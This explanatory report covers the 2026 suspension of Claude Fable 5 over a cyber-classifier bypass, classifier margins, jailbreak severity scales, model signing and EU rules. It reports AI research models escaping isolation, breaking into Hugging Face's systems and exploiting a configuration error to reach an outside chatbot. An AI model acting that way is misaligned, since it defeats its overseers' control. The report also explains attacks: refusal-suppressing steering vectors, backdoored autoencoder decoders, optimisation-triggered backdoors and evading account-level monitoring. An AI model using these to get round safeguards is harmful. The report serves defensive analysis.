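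"Underlying model" most naturally means a single set of weights, although Anthropic doesn't put it that way. If that reading is right, the product Anthropic considered safe for the public and the one it kept for vetted partners would have identical model files, including any refusals trained into the weights. The products would differ in the software around the model and the list of people allowed to use it. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers the same model with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

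Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early use, more than 95 per cent of sessions had no switch, and Anthropic said that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

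Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be perfect. An outside bug bounty, which paid researchers to report flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One testing partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites further detail from the model card. The institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. This result came from government-backed specialists, and it seems more worrying than the finding that led to the shutdown.

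### Friday 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The researchers had used prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback.

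Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations covered the jailbreak but no one described it as a national security threat.

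The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The export control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Nolan calls this the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

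On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

### What the officials and Anthropic disagreed about

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's case the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the government then acted reluctantly.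 Sacks wrote that Anthropic had put keeping its consumer model live ahead of safety, which didn't fit its image as a safety-first company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious.

This argument is stronger because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. If the public product has the dangerous abilities and classifiers are the main thing keeping users from them, an official who learns of a hole in the classifiers can't assume it is small. It might be reasonable to suspend access until someone has measured the hole.

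Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and non-universal, and that it "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if governments recalled models on this standard, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

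In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities. In its post of 30 June, it added that the model had also written exploit code in one case. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

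These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the code Amazon's researchers chose contained only easy flaws, weak and strong models would find the same ones, and the test couldn't show whether the technique also gave access to the strong model's better abilities. Finding out would require applying the technique to code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but the tests it describes used Amazon's material.

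Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the severity of the bypass. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

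### Whether it was a jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions ordinary defenders ask, which is what the model is for, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. If she is right about the questions, "jailbreak" is a misleading word for them, since it suggests that someone tricked the model into doing something it should never do. Other outsiders did use the word, including CNAS, which describes researchers who had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, but adds that the severity remained contested.

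The disagreement arises partly because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block some harmless work as well, so even a harmless request that gets past them can count as a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the technique had unlocked one of these harmless behaviours. The requests could therefore have been ordinary, as Moussouris said, and still have got past the safeguards, as the officials said.

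The exploit code fits this explanation less well. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of request that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
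| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, managing updates, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the third row. Code that demonstrates an exploit looks more like the second row, and Anthropic writes elsewhere in the same document that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the bypass probably unlocked at least one behaviour that Anthropic wanted to block for its own sake, even though a much weaker model could produce that particular result.

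The third row is also hard for the classifiers to apply. Whether finding a flaw counts as high or low risk depends on how difficult the flaw is, and a classifier that reads only the request can't determine that, because nobody has found the flaw yet. It has to either wait for the answer or block many searches that would have found nothing special.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's solution is to block more than it thinks is dangerous. It calls the extra portion a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

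A simplified classifier shows why this helps against jailbreaks. Suppose it gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how harmful the request looks, and blocks the request when

$$s(x) \ge t.$$

An attacker rewords a harmful request so that its score falls by $\delta$. The classifier still blocks it as long as

$$\delta \le s(x) - t,$$

so the lower the threshold $t$, the more the attacker has to disguise the request. Say that a search for flaws in some code scores 0.4, a request for help breaking out of a secured system scores 0.7 and a request for ransomware scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, a rewording that lowers every score by 0.2 gets help with the break-out. With a threshold of 0.3, the same rewording gets only the search for flaws. Anthropic places the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in this minor class, in which users get into the margin, or sometimes into ambiguous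 territory, without reaching the core harmful behaviours.

The reasoning assumes that rewording a request has only a limited effect on its score. A universal jailbreak that makes any request look harmless could lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1, and a wider margin would do little against it.

With the lower threshold in the example, everyone who has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in their own code also gets the weaker model. Because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, small changes in the threshold affect many people. If one cyber request in 10,000 were harmful, blocking a further 5 per cent of the harmless ones would stop about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one. Anthropic knew that blocking harmless requests would frustrate users, but chose to do so in order to release the model's other abilities widely. By 12 June, many users had complained that the safeguards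 were too broad.

At launch, the margin was even wider for biology and chemistry, and most requests in those fields went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the classifier trigger on many fewer benign biology requests while keeping some margin.

### Monitoring and stored data

Classifiers check an exchange as it happens. Anthropic combines them with refusal training, limits on who can use which product, and later analysis of usage to find patterns of misuse. The company says it aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect an attacker before they use one at scale.

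Conversations can only be analyzed later if they are stored, so starting with Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It says that it logs every time a person looks at the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and doesn't train models on it. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", many of whom had business reasons to want nothing stored.

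Stored traffic is particularly useful against an attack made up of ordinary-looking requests. Someone who asks for one flaw in one program looks like a programmer, and an analyst has to see the requests together to notice that the same person is asking about hundreds of programs belonging to different companies. Under the 30-day rule, anything Amazon's researchers sent between 9 and 11 June would still have been available when Anthropic and the government examined the report. Anthropic doesn't say whether its monitoring had noticed those prompts before officials called, so the case doesn't show how well monitoring works against someone who keeps a discovery secret.

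### The repair

In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It also worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable 5 itself in the post.

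That would be expected if the weakness was in the classifiers. Retraining the main model could have changed its other behaviour and would have required retesting everything it does. It would also have changed Mythos 5, unless Anthropic maintained two sets of weights. Replacing a classifier outside the model avoids both problems.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Anthropic in effect widened the margin again. The 99 per cent figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

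Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, and it is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block them. The repair makes more sense as protection against what the technique might have extracted from Fable 5 on harder problems, which is what the officials had worried about.

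### How far one case goes

The episode shows that Fable 5 had a narrow way past its classifiers even after Anthropic and outside teams had tested it for thousands of hours in total. It also shows how much control a provider keeps over a hosted model, since Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and change its safeguards within weeks.

The suspension does not show that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than its competitors. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and that model stayed on the market. Fable 5 was also one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test for universal jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, although such a test could easily miss a narrow jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because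 none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. By this account, the government reacted to the model's capabilities as well as to the failure of its safeguards, so the suspension is poor evidence of how badly those safeguards failed.

It is also unclear whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This could be because the bypass was never dangerous or because the government closed it early enough. Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, and the officials' account rests largely on Sacks's post and unnamed sources.

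### A scale for severity

Much of the argument in June was about whether the finding was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from informational (CJS-0) through low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2) and high (CJS-3) to critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

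| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
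| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If a technique's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. An unreliable technique scores lower on capability gain if it takes an expert to pick out the outputs that work, because the attacker then has to supply the knowledge the model was supposed to provide.

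Anthropic illustrates the axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would be severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

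Under this rule, the Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with other models is the right test of capability gain. That condition matters because a technique may be capable of more than the outputs seen so far. A jailbreak that researchers have tried only on easy flaws scores zero on the first axis, and the assessor then stops before asking how many other tasks it works on. To avoid this, the assessor would have to try harder tasks before scoring that axis.

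Adding up the scores may rank a secret, narrow technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability below a public one that helps only a little. Anthropic partly addresses this by using the total to set a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when a single output reveals a critical flaw in widely deployed software or when no repair is possible in the near future.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes while Fable 5 was still offline. Its "universality" and "unlocks" correspond to breadth and capability gain in Anthropic's draft, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent in the draft. It describes whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or for a model carrying out a long task by itself. A depth rating would have been useful for the UK institute's jailbreak,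 which became more serious over a few days as its depth increased.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, took up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Besides Anthropic, these include the company that reported the Fable 5 bypass and the two others that Anthropic had named as partners in drafting a scale.

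Developers and officials who use a common scale can still rate the same jailbreak differently, as they would have in June over capability gain. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, complains that developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide on their own when to fix them. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency make the assessment. The agencies would reproduce a reported attack, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry before the government chose a response.

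## Checks and laws that depend on whether weights were modified

Many technical checks and some legal rules depend on whether someone has changed the model, whereas a severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do. The most common technical check compares the model file with the one the developer published.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is always 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So if the fingerprint of a downloaded model matches that of the original, the two files, including their weights, are almost certainly identical.

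The user still needs a trustworthy copy of the original model's hash, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because only someone who holds the publisher's private key can produce a valid one. The publisher signs the hash with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

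The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a format that applies this to AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. A model is usually a folder that holds weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. The signing software computes a hash $d_i = H(F_i)$ for each file $F_i$ and lists it with the file's path $p_i$ in a manifest:

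$$M = \{(p_1, d_1), \dots, (p_n, d_n)\}.$$

The software signs $M$ and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. To verify the model, a user's software checks the signature on $M$, recomputes every hash and compares the results. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the check succeeds only if every component matches.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email address. Sigstore also records each signing in a log from which nobody can remove entries, according to its *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for software that implements the format. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, and IBM's *Signature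 verification* tells users how to confirm that an IBM address signed its Granite models.

A valid signature proves that a model's bytes are the ones the publisher signed. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Signing also can't reveal earlier tampering. If an insider alters the weights after training, the publisher may unknowingly sign the altered version, so the coalition recommends signing as early as possible. A publisher can also deliberately sign and distribute a malicious model. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, points out that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights, and users find out only when they run it.

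### What lies outside the signed file

The answer that a user gets depends on several things besides the weights, and the publisher's signature covers few of them.

| Component | Does the model's signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Not if the operator supplies it when the model runs |
| Adapter | Only if the publisher put it in the signed folder |
| Steering vector, or the texts used to compute it | Only if the publisher put them in the signed folder |
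| Interpretability component | Usually not, since it tends to be a separate download |
| Inference software, which runs the model | No |

Whether verification detects an adapter can depend on where the adapter is stored. IBM tells users to make sure no files have been added to the folder before they verify a Granite model. An adapter saved in that folder would therefore make verification fail, but the same adapter loaded from another folder would have the same effect on the model's answers, and verification would still pass.

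Operators often download these attachments from people they don't know. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) examines the sets of example texts that people share for computing steering vectors. It shows that someone can alter these texts slightly, so that they still look natural but produce a vector that also suppresses refusals. With the altered vectors, a small Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered between 20 and 55 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the vector, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with vectors computed from the original texts. The altered vectors mostly still did their advertised job, such as making the model answer in French, so an operator who tested only that would not have noticed the change.

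A certificate wouldn't have helped, because it can prove that someone computed the vector correctly from the published texts, but here the texts themselves are the problem. Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed the part of each vector that pointed along the refusal direction, which eliminated about 82 per cent of the increase in harmful answers. When Li and colleagues tried this on ordinary steering vectors, it removed much less of the effect. This may be because the attack works mainly by adding overlap with the refusal direction, while ordinary vectors also weaken refusals in other ways. An attacker who knew about the defence might use one of those other ways instead.

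Sparse autoencoders carry a similar risk. Researchers use them to break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. An encoder turns an activation into a list of features, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation. If the operator inserts the autoencoder into the running model, later layers receive the decoder's output instead of the original activation. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the decoder and got three language models with unchanged weights to add a line of code that nobody had asked for. In some tests, the line appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue.

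Because the encoder stayed the same, any given activation still produced the same list of features, so someone who inspected only the features could have missed the change. The inserted line was harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder can defeat refusals. But the steering experiments defeated refusals by changing activations alone, so a malicious decoder probably could too.

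More surprisingly, the inference software can affect whether a model misbehaves. Operators usually turn on optimisations that make a model faster but slightly change its results, because they alter the order or precision of the arithmetic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* that someone can alter a model's weights so that it behaves normally in unoptimised software, where people often test it, but misbehaves when an optimisation is on and the input contains a certain token. With one common optimiser, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time, averaged over seven open-weight models and four tasks. With a popular serving program that the attackers hadn't prepared for, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. In all four tasks the model chose between two answers, so these rates may not apply to longer text.

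This attack does change the weights, but before release. If the attacker is the publisher, the signature is valid and the file matches the published hash. The same file still gives different answers in testing and in deployment. The most reliable repair Wang and colleagues found was fine-tuning the model on trustworthy data, after which the attack succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time. The repaired model no longer matches the publisher's signature, so a rule that accepted only signed originals would reject the safer version.

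### Signing the configuration and proving what is running

An operator can also sign an adapter or the text of a system prompt, because the OMS software treats a model as a collection of files. OpenSSF plans to extend the format to datasets and to the instruction files that AI agents read. It also wants version 2 to combine all the signed statements about a model, such as a statement that it is a quantised copy of another model. This would help people who download quantised copies and can't compare them with the original. In July 2026 the developers were still deciding on the format. One proposal put each statement on its own line, which would let somebody remove a statement by deleting its line.

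Suppose an operator hashes the weights $\theta$, system prompt $s$, adapter $a$, steering vector $v$ and inference software $e$, and then hashes the list of results:

$$c = H\big(H(\theta),\, H(s),\, H(a),\, H(v),\, H(e)\big).$$

Two services that run the same weights with different steering vectors have the same $H(\theta)$ but different values of $c$. If the operator attaches its safety test results to $c$, any change to the vector or the software changes $c$ and shows that the results no longer apply. This would address much of the concern about steering that makes a tested model less safe. Testers would also have to use the same optimisations as the live service, which would let them see the attack by Wang and colleagues, but only if they happened to try the right token.

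A signature on stored files doesn't prove that a server has loaded them. Remote attestation is meant to provide that proof. A processor with the right hardware computes a hash of what it loads into a protected area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signed report includes a random number that the checker has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The checker then compares the hash with the expected value $c$. OpenSSF has started a group with Intel and Purdue University to work on model integrity using graphics processors. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual proposal and not a standard, would go further by signing every output, so that a reader could trace an answer to a particular model version and its training data. According to the draft, no system in commercial use does this yet.

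Attestation would be a real improvement for customers, because it could show that a hosting company runs the model it advertises and hasn't secretly attached something to it. It does much less to stop jailbreaks. The user's message isn't part of $c$, and an attested service will process a jailbreak prompt like any other text. Recording the message too would only show what the user sent. A person who runs a downloaded copy to get harmful answers also has no reason to report its configuration.

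### When the EU treats a modifier as a new provider

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models mainly by placing duties on their providers. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models.

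Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps.

When another company modifies the model, it's less obvious who has these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider if the computing used for the modification exceeds a third of what the original training used:

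$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

Modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. Those above the threshold have to document only the modification and its new training data. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, which it set high so that developers can build on existing models without much paperwork. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

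The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU AI Act, took effect in July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. None of the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, concerns the one-third threshold. The bigger change for providers of general-purpose models came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical talks with companies and expects these to continue.

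### One harmful behaviour produced in three ways

A hypothetical open-weight model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and a threshold of $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Three people each get the model to give the same dangerous answers.

One of them fine-tunes all the weights on 4 trillion tokens. Another trains a small adapter on 1.5 million tokens. The same rule of thumb slightly overestimates the compute this takes, because the original weights stay frozen. The last one searches for a prompt by running the model 100,000 times, on 500 tokens each time. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token.

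| Change | Computing used | Share of original training | File check | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fine-tune | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 40% | Fails | Yes, if the model goes on the EU market |
| Small adapter | $9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | 0.000015% | Passes if the adapter is separate, fails if merged | No |
| Optimised prompt | $10^{18}$ FLOP | 0.00017% | Passes | No |

In this example, searching for a prompt takes about eleven times as much computing as training the adapter, although only the adapter adds trained weights. Both are so far below the threshold that the difference doesn't matter. It's also doubtful whether a prompt counts as modifying the model under the guidelines, however much computing goes into finding it.

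Attackers would not realistically use a large fine-tune to remove refusals, because they don't need trillions of tokens. Huang and colleagues undid most of a Llama model's refusals with 100 harmful examples. Removing a refusal direction takes no training. An attacker can do it in the running software or in the weight matrices, and the EU threshold treats both the same, while a file check does not. The fact that both methods have the same effect is therefore a bigger problem for file checks than for the EU threshold.

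The threshold is a poor measure of lost safeguards, but the Commission didn't design it as one. The Commission's reasoning is that a modification this large changes a model's abilities or risks so much that the original documentation no longer describes it. A modifier can also calculate the figure in advance, which would be much harder with a test based on behaviour. The guidelines call the threshold indicative and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so a regulator could in principle argue that a tiny adapter had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

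Even the person who crosses the threshold wouldn't have to remove the dangerous behaviour under these rules. The original and fine-tuned models both fall below $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the new provider's duties concern documentation, copyright and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version would too, and its new provider would have to test it and reduce the risks. If someone used the adapter or the prompt instead, those duties would stay with the original provider, whose risk assessment has to include risks from how people use the model.

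### Rules that apply whether or not the weights change

Other parts of the Act depend on what a system does or what it is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone whose modification makes an AI system high-risk may become its provider. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so a company could apparently become a provider by giving a general chatbot a new system prompt and selling it as a recruitment tool, without changing its weights. The provider's duties for such uses apply only from December 2027, and Mayer Brown's list of high-risk uses does not include giving instructions for a weapon.

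The Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers anyone who puts a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and anyone who uses a system to make them. As Mayer Brown describes it, the ban applies whether the person used a fine-tune, an adapter or a prompt. The US government's export controls on Claude Fable 5 didn't depend on a change to the weights either.

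Licences can work the same way. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model family from 2024, requires all users to follow an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids using the model to develop illegal weapons or create malicious code, and forbids deliberately getting around its safety measures. If the model in the example were Llama 3.2, all three people would be in breach. A smaller obligation does depend on training, since anyone who distributes a model they made by fine-tuning Llama has to begin its name with "Llama".

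Meta's Llama licence covers the adapter and the prompt, which the EU threshold misses, but it is a contract that Meta has to enforce. Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks the terms and require them to delete the model. It has to learn about the breach first, and it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Someone who jailbreaks Llama through another company's service may never have accepted Meta's licence, in which case that company's terms apply.

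## Threat models for hosted, customisable and downloadable models

Security researchers use a threat model to state what an attacker can change, what the defender can see and how the defender can respond. Even if attackers use the same jailbreak prompt everywhere, the provider's problem depends on how the model was released. For example, Meta can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Llama, but Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every user within hours.

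Customers adapt a customisable model by sending training data to the provider. The provider trains an adapter for them on its own servers and keeps the base model frozen.

| | Hosted | Customisable | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Text, images and any settings the interface exposes | The same, plus the data that trains the adapter | Everything, including activations, weights and the software around the model |
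| What the provider can see | Requests, answers and account details | The same, plus the training data and the adapter | Little beyond download counts and the altered copies that people publish |
| What the provider can do afterwards | Update classifiers, withdraw features, close accounts or withdraw the model | The same, plus delete the adapter | Publish a new version, or ask websites to remove altered copies |

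Some models fit more than one column. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is both hosted and downloadable.

### Hosted models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for its most capable models, from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors use so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, another should stop the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm. After public release, the company relies mostly on the model's training, on classifiers and on later investigations.

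Much of the document concerns models that misbehave without an attacker, because OpenAI wrote it after a research model escaped its isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. But AI agents and human reviewers also investigate users who may be using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or trying to copy a model's abilities. They can combine evidence from several accounts.

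Linking accounts helps a provider defend against text attacks because finding a working prompt usually takes many tries. Suppose a classifier flags one failed attempt in ten, independently of the others. Someone who makes 58 attempts, the median in the successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini by Nasr and colleagues, then has a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one flag. If they spread the attempts over 58 accounts, about six accounts will have one flag each, which could look like ordinary mistakes unless the provider links the accounts.

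An attacker who copies a finished prompt from social media, or finds one using an open-weight model, leaves fewer traces. Attackers can also divide a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers of hosted models have only a narrow view of what people use the models for. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

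Detecting a problem can also be much quicker than stopping it. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. This wasn't a jailbreak, but delay matters even more with one, because closing an account can't take back an answer the user has already read. Classifiers that block an exchange as it happens are therefore more useful against someone who needs only one answer. Later investigations help more when the attacker has to keep coming back.

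A provider can also remove a method of attack. Some Claude models reject prefilled answers, so a prefilling attack can't be used on them even if it would work on their weights. A provider can also apply strict limits to the public and give vetted users more access, as OpenAI does with Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

Before public release, OpenAI runs automated attacks on its most advanced models with an internal system. It also has outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI has held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra. For a hosted model, attacking the whole service with a user's access is the right kind of worst-case test,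 though it wouldn't show what someone could do with stolen weights.

### Models that customers can train

When a customer trains an adapter through a hosted service, the provider's servers run the optimisation. An attacker therefore needs only training examples and the money to pay for the run, not a copy of the weights. Other customers see no change, because the software applies the adapter only to the attacker's requests.

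The provider can intervene before, during and after training. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences that change the training itself, for example by adding safety examples or an extra term to the loss, from defences that repair the model afterwards with more training or small edits to the weights. Both require the provider to control the training process, so they can't stop someone who trains a downloaded copy.

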